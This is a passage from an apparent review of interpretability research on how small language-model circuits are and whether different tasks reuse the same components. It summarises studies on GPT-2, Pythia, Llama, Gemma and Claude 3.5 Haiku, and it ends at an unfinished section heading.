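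Draye and colleagues made models sparse after pretraining. They added a gate to every attention connection between two tokens and trained the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss within a set limit. In OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights, only 0.44% of the connections stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the sparsified models needed up to 100 times fewer edges. This method works at a much larger scale than training from scratch, but it simplifies only how information moves between tokens. The circuits were also found in the altered model, which could do a task differently from the original.

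Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stay closer to the original weights. They approximate a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each intermediate coordinate reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so it can serve as a node in a circuit. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the small errors added up and the loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, slightly better than the 3.45 of a model trained sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. The whole procedure used 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for sparse pretraining.

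The two methods produced circuits of similar quality on two of four tasks. On the other two, including indirect object identification, ablating the circuits did damage in the decomposed model but almost none in the sparse-pretrained model. An ordinary model may therefore yield compact circuits without being trained for them, though Yan and colleagues caution that their units interact and don't always have a single meaning. They replaced only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model they tried.

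## How small a circuit is

Yan and colleagues measured the size of each circuit by counting both the units they kept and the nonzero weights through which those units read and write. These counts can differ a lot. Standard methods can rewrite any weight matrix exactly as a sum of simple components, and a few of these may be enough for a task, but each one connects to almost every input and output. The last matrix in an MLP block of GPT-2 small reads from 3,072 neurons and writes to 768 coordinates, so ten such components would have about 38,400 connections. Yan and colleagues found that exact factorisations of this kind needed more connections than their own sparse factorisation to preserve the same behaviour.

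### Few nodes, few edges and few active units

A circuit can therefore be sparse because it has few nodes or because it has few edges. Researchers also call a model or feature dictionary sparse when only a few of its units are active on a given input. This kind of sparsity does not depend on which circuit an analyst later selects.

A model can have few active units but a great many connections between them. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a dictionary of 10 million features for an 18-layer language model. On average, only 88 features were active at each token, or 0.0009% of the dictionary. At that rate, a 20-token prompt would have about 1,760 active features, which form about 1.5 million pairs. Ameisen and colleagues report that the graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges.

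Changing a model can also make it sparser in one sense and denser in another. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compares two copies of GPT-2 small. One was given further ordinary training, and the other was trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its token embeddings. On sentences from the indirect-object task, the robust copy had 26% fewer active dictionary features at the positions that matter (1,196 compared with 1,612). But it needed 1,000 edges to recover 70% of the behaviour, about twice as many as the ordinary copy.

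### What the percentage depends on

Which of the two copies has the smaller circuit changes when the circuit must recover more of the behaviour. The table shows how many of the 32,491 edges recovered each share.

| Behaviour recovered | Ordinary copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 (1.6%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 85% | 1,000 (3.1%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 90% | 4,000 (12%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 95% | 16,000 (49%) | 2,000 (6.2%) |

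The share of edges that the ordinary copy uses for this task can be accurately reported as 1.6% or 49%, depending on how much a circuit is required to recover. The paper counts a subgraph as a circuit only if it recovers at least 85%, but other studies have accepted less. The paper's figures are also upper limits, because the search tested only certain sizes and added edges in order of estimated importance. A better ranking might reach 95% with fewer edges.

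The percentage of a model that a circuit takes up depends on how the model's parts are counted. The indirect-object circuit has 18% of GPT-2 small's heads, but 1.1% of its nodes if each head counts separately at each token position. When the parts are dictionary features, the analyst chooses how many there are. Arora and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B and found that dictionary size made little difference to circuit size. If a circuit has the same number of features in both, its percentage in the larger dictionary is about a quarter of that in the smaller one.

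In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for a circuit's edges with a method called ACDC. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, or 0.2%, which is the best-known small percentage for a circuit. ACDC starts with the complete graph and works backwards from the output. It replaces the activation at each edge with its value from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the output probabilities move from those of the intact model. If the distance grows by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

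Researchers had already found all 68 edges by hand, and the circuit included all five types of component in the earlier account. This is good evidence that the method can recover a known circuit, but weaker evidence about how small circuits are, because the analyst chooses the threshold and a higher threshold removes more edges. Conmy and colleagues also report that the method is not robust. Its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and, in one case, changed with the order in which it tried the edges.

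### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues found circuits made of dictionary features, which are much smaller units than heads and MLP blocks. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Some of the sentences put a phrase between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb. They needed about 1,500 of what they called neurons to account for half of it.

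As Marks and colleagues point out, the comparison favours features because their feature circuits include error nodes for what the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. Each error node is a vector with hundreds of coordinates, whereas a neuron is a single number. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The researchers also left the earliest layers intact during these tests, because those layers mostly handle specific words and the test sentences used different ones.

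A circuit small enough to draw accounted for much less of the behaviour. To keep their main case study manageable, the researchers raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left. These nodes form a readable mechanism in which some features detect whether the subject is plural, others detect the start of a phrase or clause that modifies the subject, and a last group promotes the matching verb. But the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, so about four fifths of the preference depends on parts outside it.

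An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged from examples that 55 were irrelevant to the profession, and ablated those 55. On biographies with both genders in both professions, accuracy rose from 62% to 88%, and the share of outputs that matched the person's gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance.

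### Two hundred neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues argue that neurons had given poor results mainly because researchers measured the wrong values. An MLP block computes the activations of its hidden neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output. Marks and colleagues had used coordinates of the output. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

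One hidden neuron can affect nearly all the output coordinates, because it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the output. In Llama 3.1 8B this vector has 4,096 entries, so an analyst may need thousands of coordinates to capture the effect of one neuron. Arora and colleagues also suggest that training is more likely to align useful properties with individual neurons than with output coordinates, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately. The output coordinates could be rotated, and the neighbouring matrices adjusted to match, with almost no change to what the model computes.

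The experiment used the same four kinds of agreement sentence as Marks and colleagues. For each kind, the researchers scored every node on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring nodes and set the others to their average activations. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits when the attribution method was integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared with RelP, which freezes the model's nonlinear steps. About 200 nodes gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

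RelP needed one correction for these models because their MLP blocks multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose both equal x, and x is 3. The output is 9, but the gradient is 6, so the gradient times the input is 18, twice the output. The researchers therefore halve the gradient at each such multiplication. In their set-up, integrated gradients needed ten times as many backward passes as RelP.

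Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 hidden neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Arora and colleagues count a neuron at each token position as a separate node, so the circuit's 200 nodes include at most 200 different neurons, or 0.044% of the total. If "The athlete that the managers like" takes up six tokens, there are 2,752,512 possible nodes, and the circuit contains 0.007% of them.

This is strong evidence that a small set of neurons can carry one grammatical distinction in a fairly large model. The researchers found the same advantage for hidden neurons in two Gemma 2 models, and also without matched pairs of sentences to compare. But these circuits include only MLP neurons. The attention heads, which must carry information about the subject to the verb's position, kept running throughout.

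The circuit is also less sparse in its edges than in its nodes. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges between them in each example. They needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. That is an average of at least 100 outgoing edges per neuron, far too many for a person to follow.

| Unit | Study | Model and task | Circuit size | Behaviour kept |
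|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, indirect object | 26 of 144 (18%) | 87% |
| Edges between components | Conmy and colleagues | GPT-2 small, greater-than | 68 of about 32,000 (0.2%) | Judged by match with a handmade circuit |
| Edges between components | *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* | GPT-2 small after further ordinary training, indirect object | 16,000 of 32,491 (49%) | 95% |
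| Dictionary features | Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M, agreement | Fewer than 100 | More than half |
| Output coordinates | Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M, agreement | About 1,500 | Half |
| Hidden neurons | Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, agreement | About 200 (at most 0.044% of neurons) | Nearly all |

The studies in the table used different models and tasks, and they left different parts of the model running. Wang and colleagues selected heads and left all the MLP blocks intact, while Arora and colleagues selected neurons and left all the heads intact, so neither percentage describes the whole mechanism. The low percentages further down the table therefore don't show that finer units always give smaller circuits.

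### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues look for the circuit behind a single prediction, such as "Austin" after "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They call the result an attribution graph and build it in five steps.

1. They train a dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks in that layer and all later ones. Training penalises inaccurate outputs and active features.
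2. They put the features in place of the MLP neurons, which gives a "replacement model". The best version for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.
3. For the prompt they want to explain, they add error terms that make up the difference between the features' output and the original's. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values.
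4. They draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The weight of an edge is the activation of the source feature multiplied by a fixed connection strength.
5. They prune the graph.

After the third step, the replacement model's output on that prompt matches the original exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

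To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output through all possible paths. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, the total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths with two edges, and so on. If a Texas feature supplies half of the input to the output "Austin", and the token "Dallas" supplies 80% of that feature's input, then the path from "Dallas" through the Texas feature contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

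By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. They call these thresholds arbitrary. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. Their figures for one prompt about an acronym show that the result depends directly on the threshold. The score here is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features and tokens still in the graph, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

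| Influence kept | Nodes | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are larger than these, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers make them readable by grouping related features by hand.

Using a cross-layer dictionary also shortens the graph. With a separate dictionary for each layer, a prompt about Copenhagen produced a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer dictionary replaced them with features in the first layer. If the original model strengthens "Copenhagen" step by step, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

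Much of the remaining mechanism is in parts that the graph can't explain. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had an average reconstruction error of about 22%. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not how an induction head located that mention.

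Interventions in the original model partly support the graphs. The influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were fairly accurate for the layer immediately after an intervention but much worse over many layers.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and found them satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one success, the question about Dallas, the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct route. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

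Arora and colleagues traced the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons instead of trained features. They excluded 12 neurons by hand, and the search returned 257 others. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. This agreement across models and units is good evidence for the intermediate step through Texas, but is less informative about the other 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Gao and colleagues, whose sparse training made circuits about 16 times smaller, regard size as only a proxy for interpretability.

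### Fixed sizes and simple sentences

Many studies fix the circuit's size in advance and then measure how well it does. The main comparisons in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, for example, use circuits with 5% of the model's edges. This allows a comparison of search methods, but it doesn't show that 5% is enough. In one set of results for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the circuits had faithfulness scores between −0.85 and 0.40 on the same type of sentence that was used to find them. These circuits had about 1,600 edges. The 1,000-edge circuit in the ordinary copy of GPT-2 small recovered 85% of the behaviour, so finding a small circuit evidently depends a good deal on the search.

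The test sentences also make small circuits more likely. In the agreement task, every sentence of a given kind has the same structure, and mean ablation preserves whatever the sentences share, including that a verb comes next. The circuit only has to supply what varies, mostly whether the subject is singular or plural. Two hundred neurons may be enough for that distinction, but the model uses many more to process the sentence.

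### Back-up components

A circuit can also be small because it leaves out working parts that duplicate those it contains, as with the two parallel sub-circuits that Wang and colleagues imagined. Suppose two heads can each give the right answer a lead of 3, and having both adds nothing. ACDC tests the first head, finds that the lead is still 3 without it, and removes it. It keeps the second head, because removing that too would reduce the lead to 0. Ablating the second head in the full model would reveal the omission, because the first head would still produce a lead of 3.

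In this example both heads are active all the time, whereas in self-repair a component becomes important only after another one fails, as the back-up name movers do in the indirect-object circuit. An analyst describing what the model normally does could reasonably leave such heads out, but someone trying to remove a behaviour by deleting its circuit needs to know about them.

Korznikov and colleagues found signs of duplication even in a model they had trained to use few neurons at a time. They looked for circuits of 20 neurons behind 16 predictions. Fourteen of these circuits reproduced at least 95% of the probability the full model gave its answer, but ablating the circuit reduced that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some answers, such as "mirror", a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but the answer kept much of its probability when the circuit was ablated. Korznikov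 and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways.

One remedy is to ablate the apparent substitutes first, then check whether a component that seemed unimportant has become necessary. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* includes such a check, but only for circuits of 10 to 14 components, which were far from faithful. Not every small circuit has hidden substitutes. The neuron circuits for agreement in Llama 3.1 8B scored almost perfectly on completeness, so the model's other neurons could do little to replace them.

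### Behaviours that draw on a lot of knowledge

Agreement and indirect-object tasks require little knowledge of the world. Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on a public benchmark of circuit-finding methods, using it to select edges between whole components of Llama 3.1. The benchmark measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over all circuit sizes, so a method that finds tiny, faithful circuits scores close to 0. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0 with less than 15% of the edges, and 1 with 15% or more, would score 0.15.

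RelP scored 0.01 on indirect objects and 0.00 on arithmetic, but 0.15 on both sets of school science questions. Choosing edges at random gave about 0.74 on every task. Knowledge may not be the main reason RelP's science scores were higher than its other two, because the science questions are multiple-choice and RelP also scored 0.11 on a multiple-choice task that needs little outside knowledge.

Results are similar for exam questions on a wider range of subjects. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for a separate circuit behind a model's answer to each question. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 edges (1.3%) consistently reached a faithfulness score of about 0.6. A small part of the model can therefore reproduce much of its behaviour on a question, but a good deal is still missing, even though each circuit covers only one question.

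*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for natural-language tasks are larger than those for algorithmic tasks and preserve less of the behaviour. In Llama-7B, a circuit for factual questions had 312 nodes and preserved 85% of the behaviour, while one for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, had 734 nodes and preserved 74%. The variety of the examples may matter more than whether they involve facts.

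The state-capitals task suggests why the variety of questions would affect a circuit's size. Arora and colleagues found one neuron that promotes capitals in general, and weakening it made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of their 50 questions. The Texas neurons matter only for questions about Texas. If such a neuron has an effect of 1 on one question and none on the other 49, its average effect is 0.02, and a search that keeps only nodes with an average of at least 0.05 would discard it. The resulting circuit would be small and include the general step from a state to its capital, but it would lack the facts about each state. A circuit that could answer all 50 questions would need the neurons for every state involved, and it would grow as the researchers added states.

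## Whether shared components mean a shared procedure

The neuron that promotes state capitals in general is active on every question about a capital, so it belongs to the circuits for many questions. This is reuse, in which one part of a model contributes to several behaviours. In composition, parts combine into a larger computation, as when neurons for Texas and neurons for capitals together produce "Austin". A model can reuse a part without combining it with anything new, or combine parts that it uses nowhere else.

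When the circuits for two tasks overlap, the model may be solving both tasks by the same procedure, such as picking one item from a list and copying it. But the overlap may also consist of components that every task needs, such as those that work out which words are in the input. Researchers could learn about many behaviours by studying a few if the procedure were shared, but they would learn little about any of them from components that every task needs. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two things that can change when a head serves a second task: which facts it responds to, and how its output affects later components. If either changes, the head does a different job in the second task.

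### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

The best-known evidence for a shared procedure comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared the indirect-object task with one about coloured objects. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 small did poorly on the coloured-objects task, so they used the larger GPT-2 Medium after confirming that it has a similar indirect-object circuit.

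Working backwards from the logits by path patching, they found three steps in the colour task.

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" in the question has appeared before.
2. Content-gatherer heads carry information about the pencil to the end of the prompt.
3. Mover heads use that information to attend to a colour, and copy it.

The indirect-object circuit has the same first and last steps as the colour circuit, but the middle step differs. Its inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, whereas the colour circuit's content gatherers steer them towards the right colour. Among the most important 2% of heads at each stage, the two circuits shared 25 of 32 (78%). The other seven were three inhibition heads and a negative mover head for names, and three content gatherers for colours.

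GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active on this task too, but attended to all the colours, including the right one, so their signal was useless. When the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

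That jump in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used their knowledge of which colours were wrong when they changed the heads. Directing the negative mover's attention to the wrong answers was bound to help, and that change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The response of the mover heads is better evidence of a shared procedure. On the colour task, changing the inhibition heads reduced the movers' attention to the wrong colours by 8.7% on average and roughly tripled the movers' contribution to the right answer. An account of how these heads interact in sentences about names therefore correctly predicted their behaviour on a task with different grammar and vocabulary.

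In GPT-2 Medium, circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. The circuit for the greater-than task had 18 components, of which three also belonged to the indirect-object circuit and four to the colour circuit. A circuit for naming the capital of a country had 16 components and shared four with both, all of them mover heads. These overlaps aren't strictly comparable with the 78% figure, because these two circuits include MLP blocks and the main comparison covered only attention heads.

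The overlap was smaller in larger models. Of the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none were the same in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the top heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 XL behaved as mover heads on both tasks, and one behaved as a negative mover on both. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a bigger model has more ways to produce the same result, so it is less likely to rely on exactly the same heads for both tasks.

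*Weight Patching* (2026) describes a similar pattern in six instruction-following tasks. In all six, some parts of the model supply the instruction, others gather it and others carry it out, but the tasks shared few of their most important heads and neurons. Low overlap in components therefore doesn't rule out a shared procedure.

### Number sequences and string edits

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, chose three tasks that share an obvious idea: continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. Each series was spread over several short sentences, with one person born in February, for example, the next in March and so on. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for all three tasks included the same three attention heads, in the fifth, eighth and tenth layers. Removing any one of these heads from a task's circuit cut the right answer's lead by 28% to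 73%.

The heads also appeared to do the same job each time. Lan and colleagues gave the model months in order mixed with numerals in random order. The earliest of the three heads linked each month to other months but did not attend to the numerals, so it seems to detect members of an ordered series. The second passes this information to the end of the text. The third attends to the latest member and promotes its successor, although an MLP block in the same layer probably contributes most to finding that successor.

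Lan and colleagues found counterparts to the first and third heads in Llama-2-7B, a much larger model. When they ablated the heads that matter for continuing sequences, the model failed at least 92% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20 to 33% when they ablated random heads. They conclude that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. The comparison with random heads shows that the failures weren't due only to the number of heads removed. But ablating heads that the model needs for all text would have had the same effect, so this result is weaker evidence of a shared procedure than the attention patterns are.

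The importance of attention heads can carry over unevenly from one kind of prompt to another. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for heads in Pythia-410M that respond to how often two symbols occur in a meaningless string. They ablated eight of these heads while the model read sixteen ordinary sentences and judged which of two claims had more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. But heads chosen for one arrangement of the symbols sometimes failed on another. Scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 means that patching the heads reproduced the whole effect and 0 means that it was no better than not patching.

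In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) looked for both reuse and composition in a small encoder-decoder transformer. They trained the model, which has 58 million parameters, to edit strings of symbols in ten ways, and learned a mask over neuron activations for each operation to identify its circuit. For most pairs of circuits, 20 to 30% of the neurons that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in both. This overlap was 36 to 42% among the circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting it by one place, but these circuits performed worse on other operations than circuits with less overlap did.

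Similar outputs can make two circuits look more alike than they are. The circuit for copying a string scored 0.64 out of 1 on swapping the first and last symbols, because swapping leaves most of the string unchanged. It scored 0.01 on the symbols where the two operations differ.

Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that was in either. The circuit for "repeat" turns *abc* into *abcabc*, and the circuit for "reverse" turns it into *cba*. Neither could do "echo", which turns *abc* into *abcc*, but the merged circuit did it 78% of the time. The merged circuit has an ability that its parts lack, which is composition in one sense. But it can't be running one procedure after the other, because repeating and reversing *abc* gives *cbacba*. The full model could already echo with more than 95% accuracy, so merging the circuits may have restored enough of the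 model for that ability to return.

Merging also lowered accuracy on reversing, from 96% for the reversing circuit alone to 45% after the researchers merged it with the circuit for swapping. If the circuits were independent modules, merging them shouldn't have damaged either. Mondorf and colleagues claim only some degree of modularity, and they note that a small model trained on a single artificial dataset may not resemble a large language model.

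### One addition feature in many contexts

Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that perform the same narrow operation in very different texts. When the model adds 36 and 59, one feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. The researchers then looked for other texts that activate this feature.

Many of these passages were not arithmetic problems. One was a table of astronomical observations in which the model had to predict when a measurement would end. The measurement had begun at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so minute 45 was a good guess. Another passage cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9,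 the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

This is stronger evidence than a count of shared parts, because the replacement changed the answer from one specific number to another, as the account of the feature predicts. The change indicates that the feature computes the same thing in a citation as in a sum, whereas failure after an ablation would show only that the model needed the feature.

Lindsey and colleagues also give an example of composition. To complete "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model has to use 9 without answering "9". The features for 4 + 5 promoted "9" as an answer, as they do by default, but they also activated features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, helped determine which effect prevailed, and the model answered 27.

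The researchers found similar reuse across languages. They asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and grouped the features that seemed independent of language. Of these 27 features, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three pruned graphs. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question used. The replacement needed six times the normal activation, so the model wasn't operating under natural conditions.

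Anthropic reports that languages share more circuitry in larger models, but in the GPT-2 family, overlap between the top heads fell as models grew. These results are compatible because a larger model has more heads that can do a given job, but may also represent concepts more abstractly, so that the same features are useful in more contexts.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

Most of these studies started with tasks that the researchers had reason to think were related. Li and Subramani included unrelated tasks and tested whether each circuit was consistent, meaning that mostly the same units recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that the circuit matters more to its own task than other tasks' circuits do.

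The study tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, an attribution method scored every unit, and the top 10% formed the circuit for that example. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

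Let Cᵢ be the circuit for example i, S the circuit for its task, and S_A and S_B the circuits for tasks A and B. Vertical bars count the units in a set. The three measures are

reuse = average over all examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Jaccard overlap = |S_A ∩ S_B| / |S_A ∪ S_B|

specificity gap = accuracy lost on A when ablating S_A − average accuracy lost on A when ablating each other task's circuit

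Suppose task A has three examples, with circuits {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 6, 7}. Units 1, 2 and 3 are each in at least half of these circuits, so S_A = {1, 2, 3}. S_A covers 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the circuits, so reuse, the average, is 67%. If task B's circuit is {1, 2, 8}, the two tasks share two of four distinct units, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.5. Now suppose accuracy on A falls by 60 points when A's circuit is ablated, by 50 when B's is, and by 40 when a third task's is. The specificity gap is 60 minus the average of 50 and 40, which is 15 points.

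Li and Subramani's main attribution method was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. They repeated everything with RelP.

| Unit | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

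Under EAP-IG, the component circuits were very consistent, but ablating a task's own circuit damaged performance on that task barely more than ablating another task's circuit. With neuron circuits, ablating the task's own circuit did much more damage than ablating another task's, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only a tiny part of each example's circuit. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

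Overlap between tasks accounts for much of the difference. In Gemma 2 2B, the component circuit for addition shared, on average, about 20 units with another task's circuit, with four units only in the addition circuit and three only in the other. The overlap was therefore roughly 20/27, or 0.74. The neuron circuits shared about 25 neurons out of more than 3,200. Only the two sets of science questions had neuron circuits that overlapped substantially.

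The Gemma figures also show a weakness in the test. The top 10% of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components is about 24 units, and for most tasks nearly all of them were MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so two circuits that each include over 20 of them are bound to overlap, and a model that loses that many will probably fail at any task. This is less of a problem for the Llama and Qwen circuits, which contained more heads, although the addition circuits in Llama 3.2 3B still included all 28 of its MLP blocks.

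Some of the lack of specificity therefore comes from treating a block with thousands of neurons as a single unit. The attribution method also matters. With RelP, the two Gemma models had specificity gaps of over 13 points, while the gaps in the other three models stayed close to zero.

The two methods also found different circuits for the same task, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. Overlap between circuits from two studies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether both used the same method, since a shared bias toward certain components could produce much of it.

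### Consistency during training

Li and Subramani also measured consistency at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a model trained on about 4 trillion tokens, using a stricter measure that counted only components appearing in at least 95% of the examples. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and reuse was between 0 and 26% for the rest of the main stage of pretraining.

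The final stage, with specially selected data, raised reuse to at least 30% on the question about colours but lowered it to 7% on indirect objects. These were the two tasks on which accuracy changed most during training.

Accuracy on most of the tasks was near chance until the final stage, so the experiment can't establish that the model starts with general machinery and later develops more varied ways of handling each example. A circuit for a task that the model can't do may only show which components affect its guesses. The clearest exception is the indirect-object task, where a larger circuit, made from the top 30% of components, was necessary from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage and much less necessary afterwards.

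### What the shared and unshared parts do

Li and Subramani looked for task-specific components by comparing pairs of tasks. They ablated the components shared by both circuits and, separately, those found in only one, including only components that appeared in every example. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in one task's circuit generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that task.

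By contrast, ablating the components that were only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. Component circuits can therefore be specific to a task, at least when the task has an unusual demand such as calculating a sum.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani did not examine the MLP blocks further. One of the heads sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. This common pattern, called an attention sink, carries little information about the task. Another head attended to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions more than most heads do.

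The third head is harder to classify as either general machinery or part of a shared algorithm. It directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in indirect-object sentences. Li and Subramani reasonably call it general-purpose, but finding the items that the question is about is also a step in a procedure. They examined only 16 prompts per task and did not test how the head's output affects later components.

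In Gemma 2 2B, features behaved mostly like neurons, with similar specificity but much less consistency than components. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gap, measured as a share of the model's original accuracy, was 28.3% for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were smaller, averaging 226 units compared with 2,242 for neuron circuits.

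Units that appear consistently across examples may be the wrong ones to study, as the indirect-object task shows. When Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the sentences, the model still got every answer right. When they instead ablated the top 10% of features for each sentence, the probability of the right name collapsed. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ from sentence to sentence. A search for units that appear in most examples would therefore miss the features that determine the name.

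### Whether the results conflict

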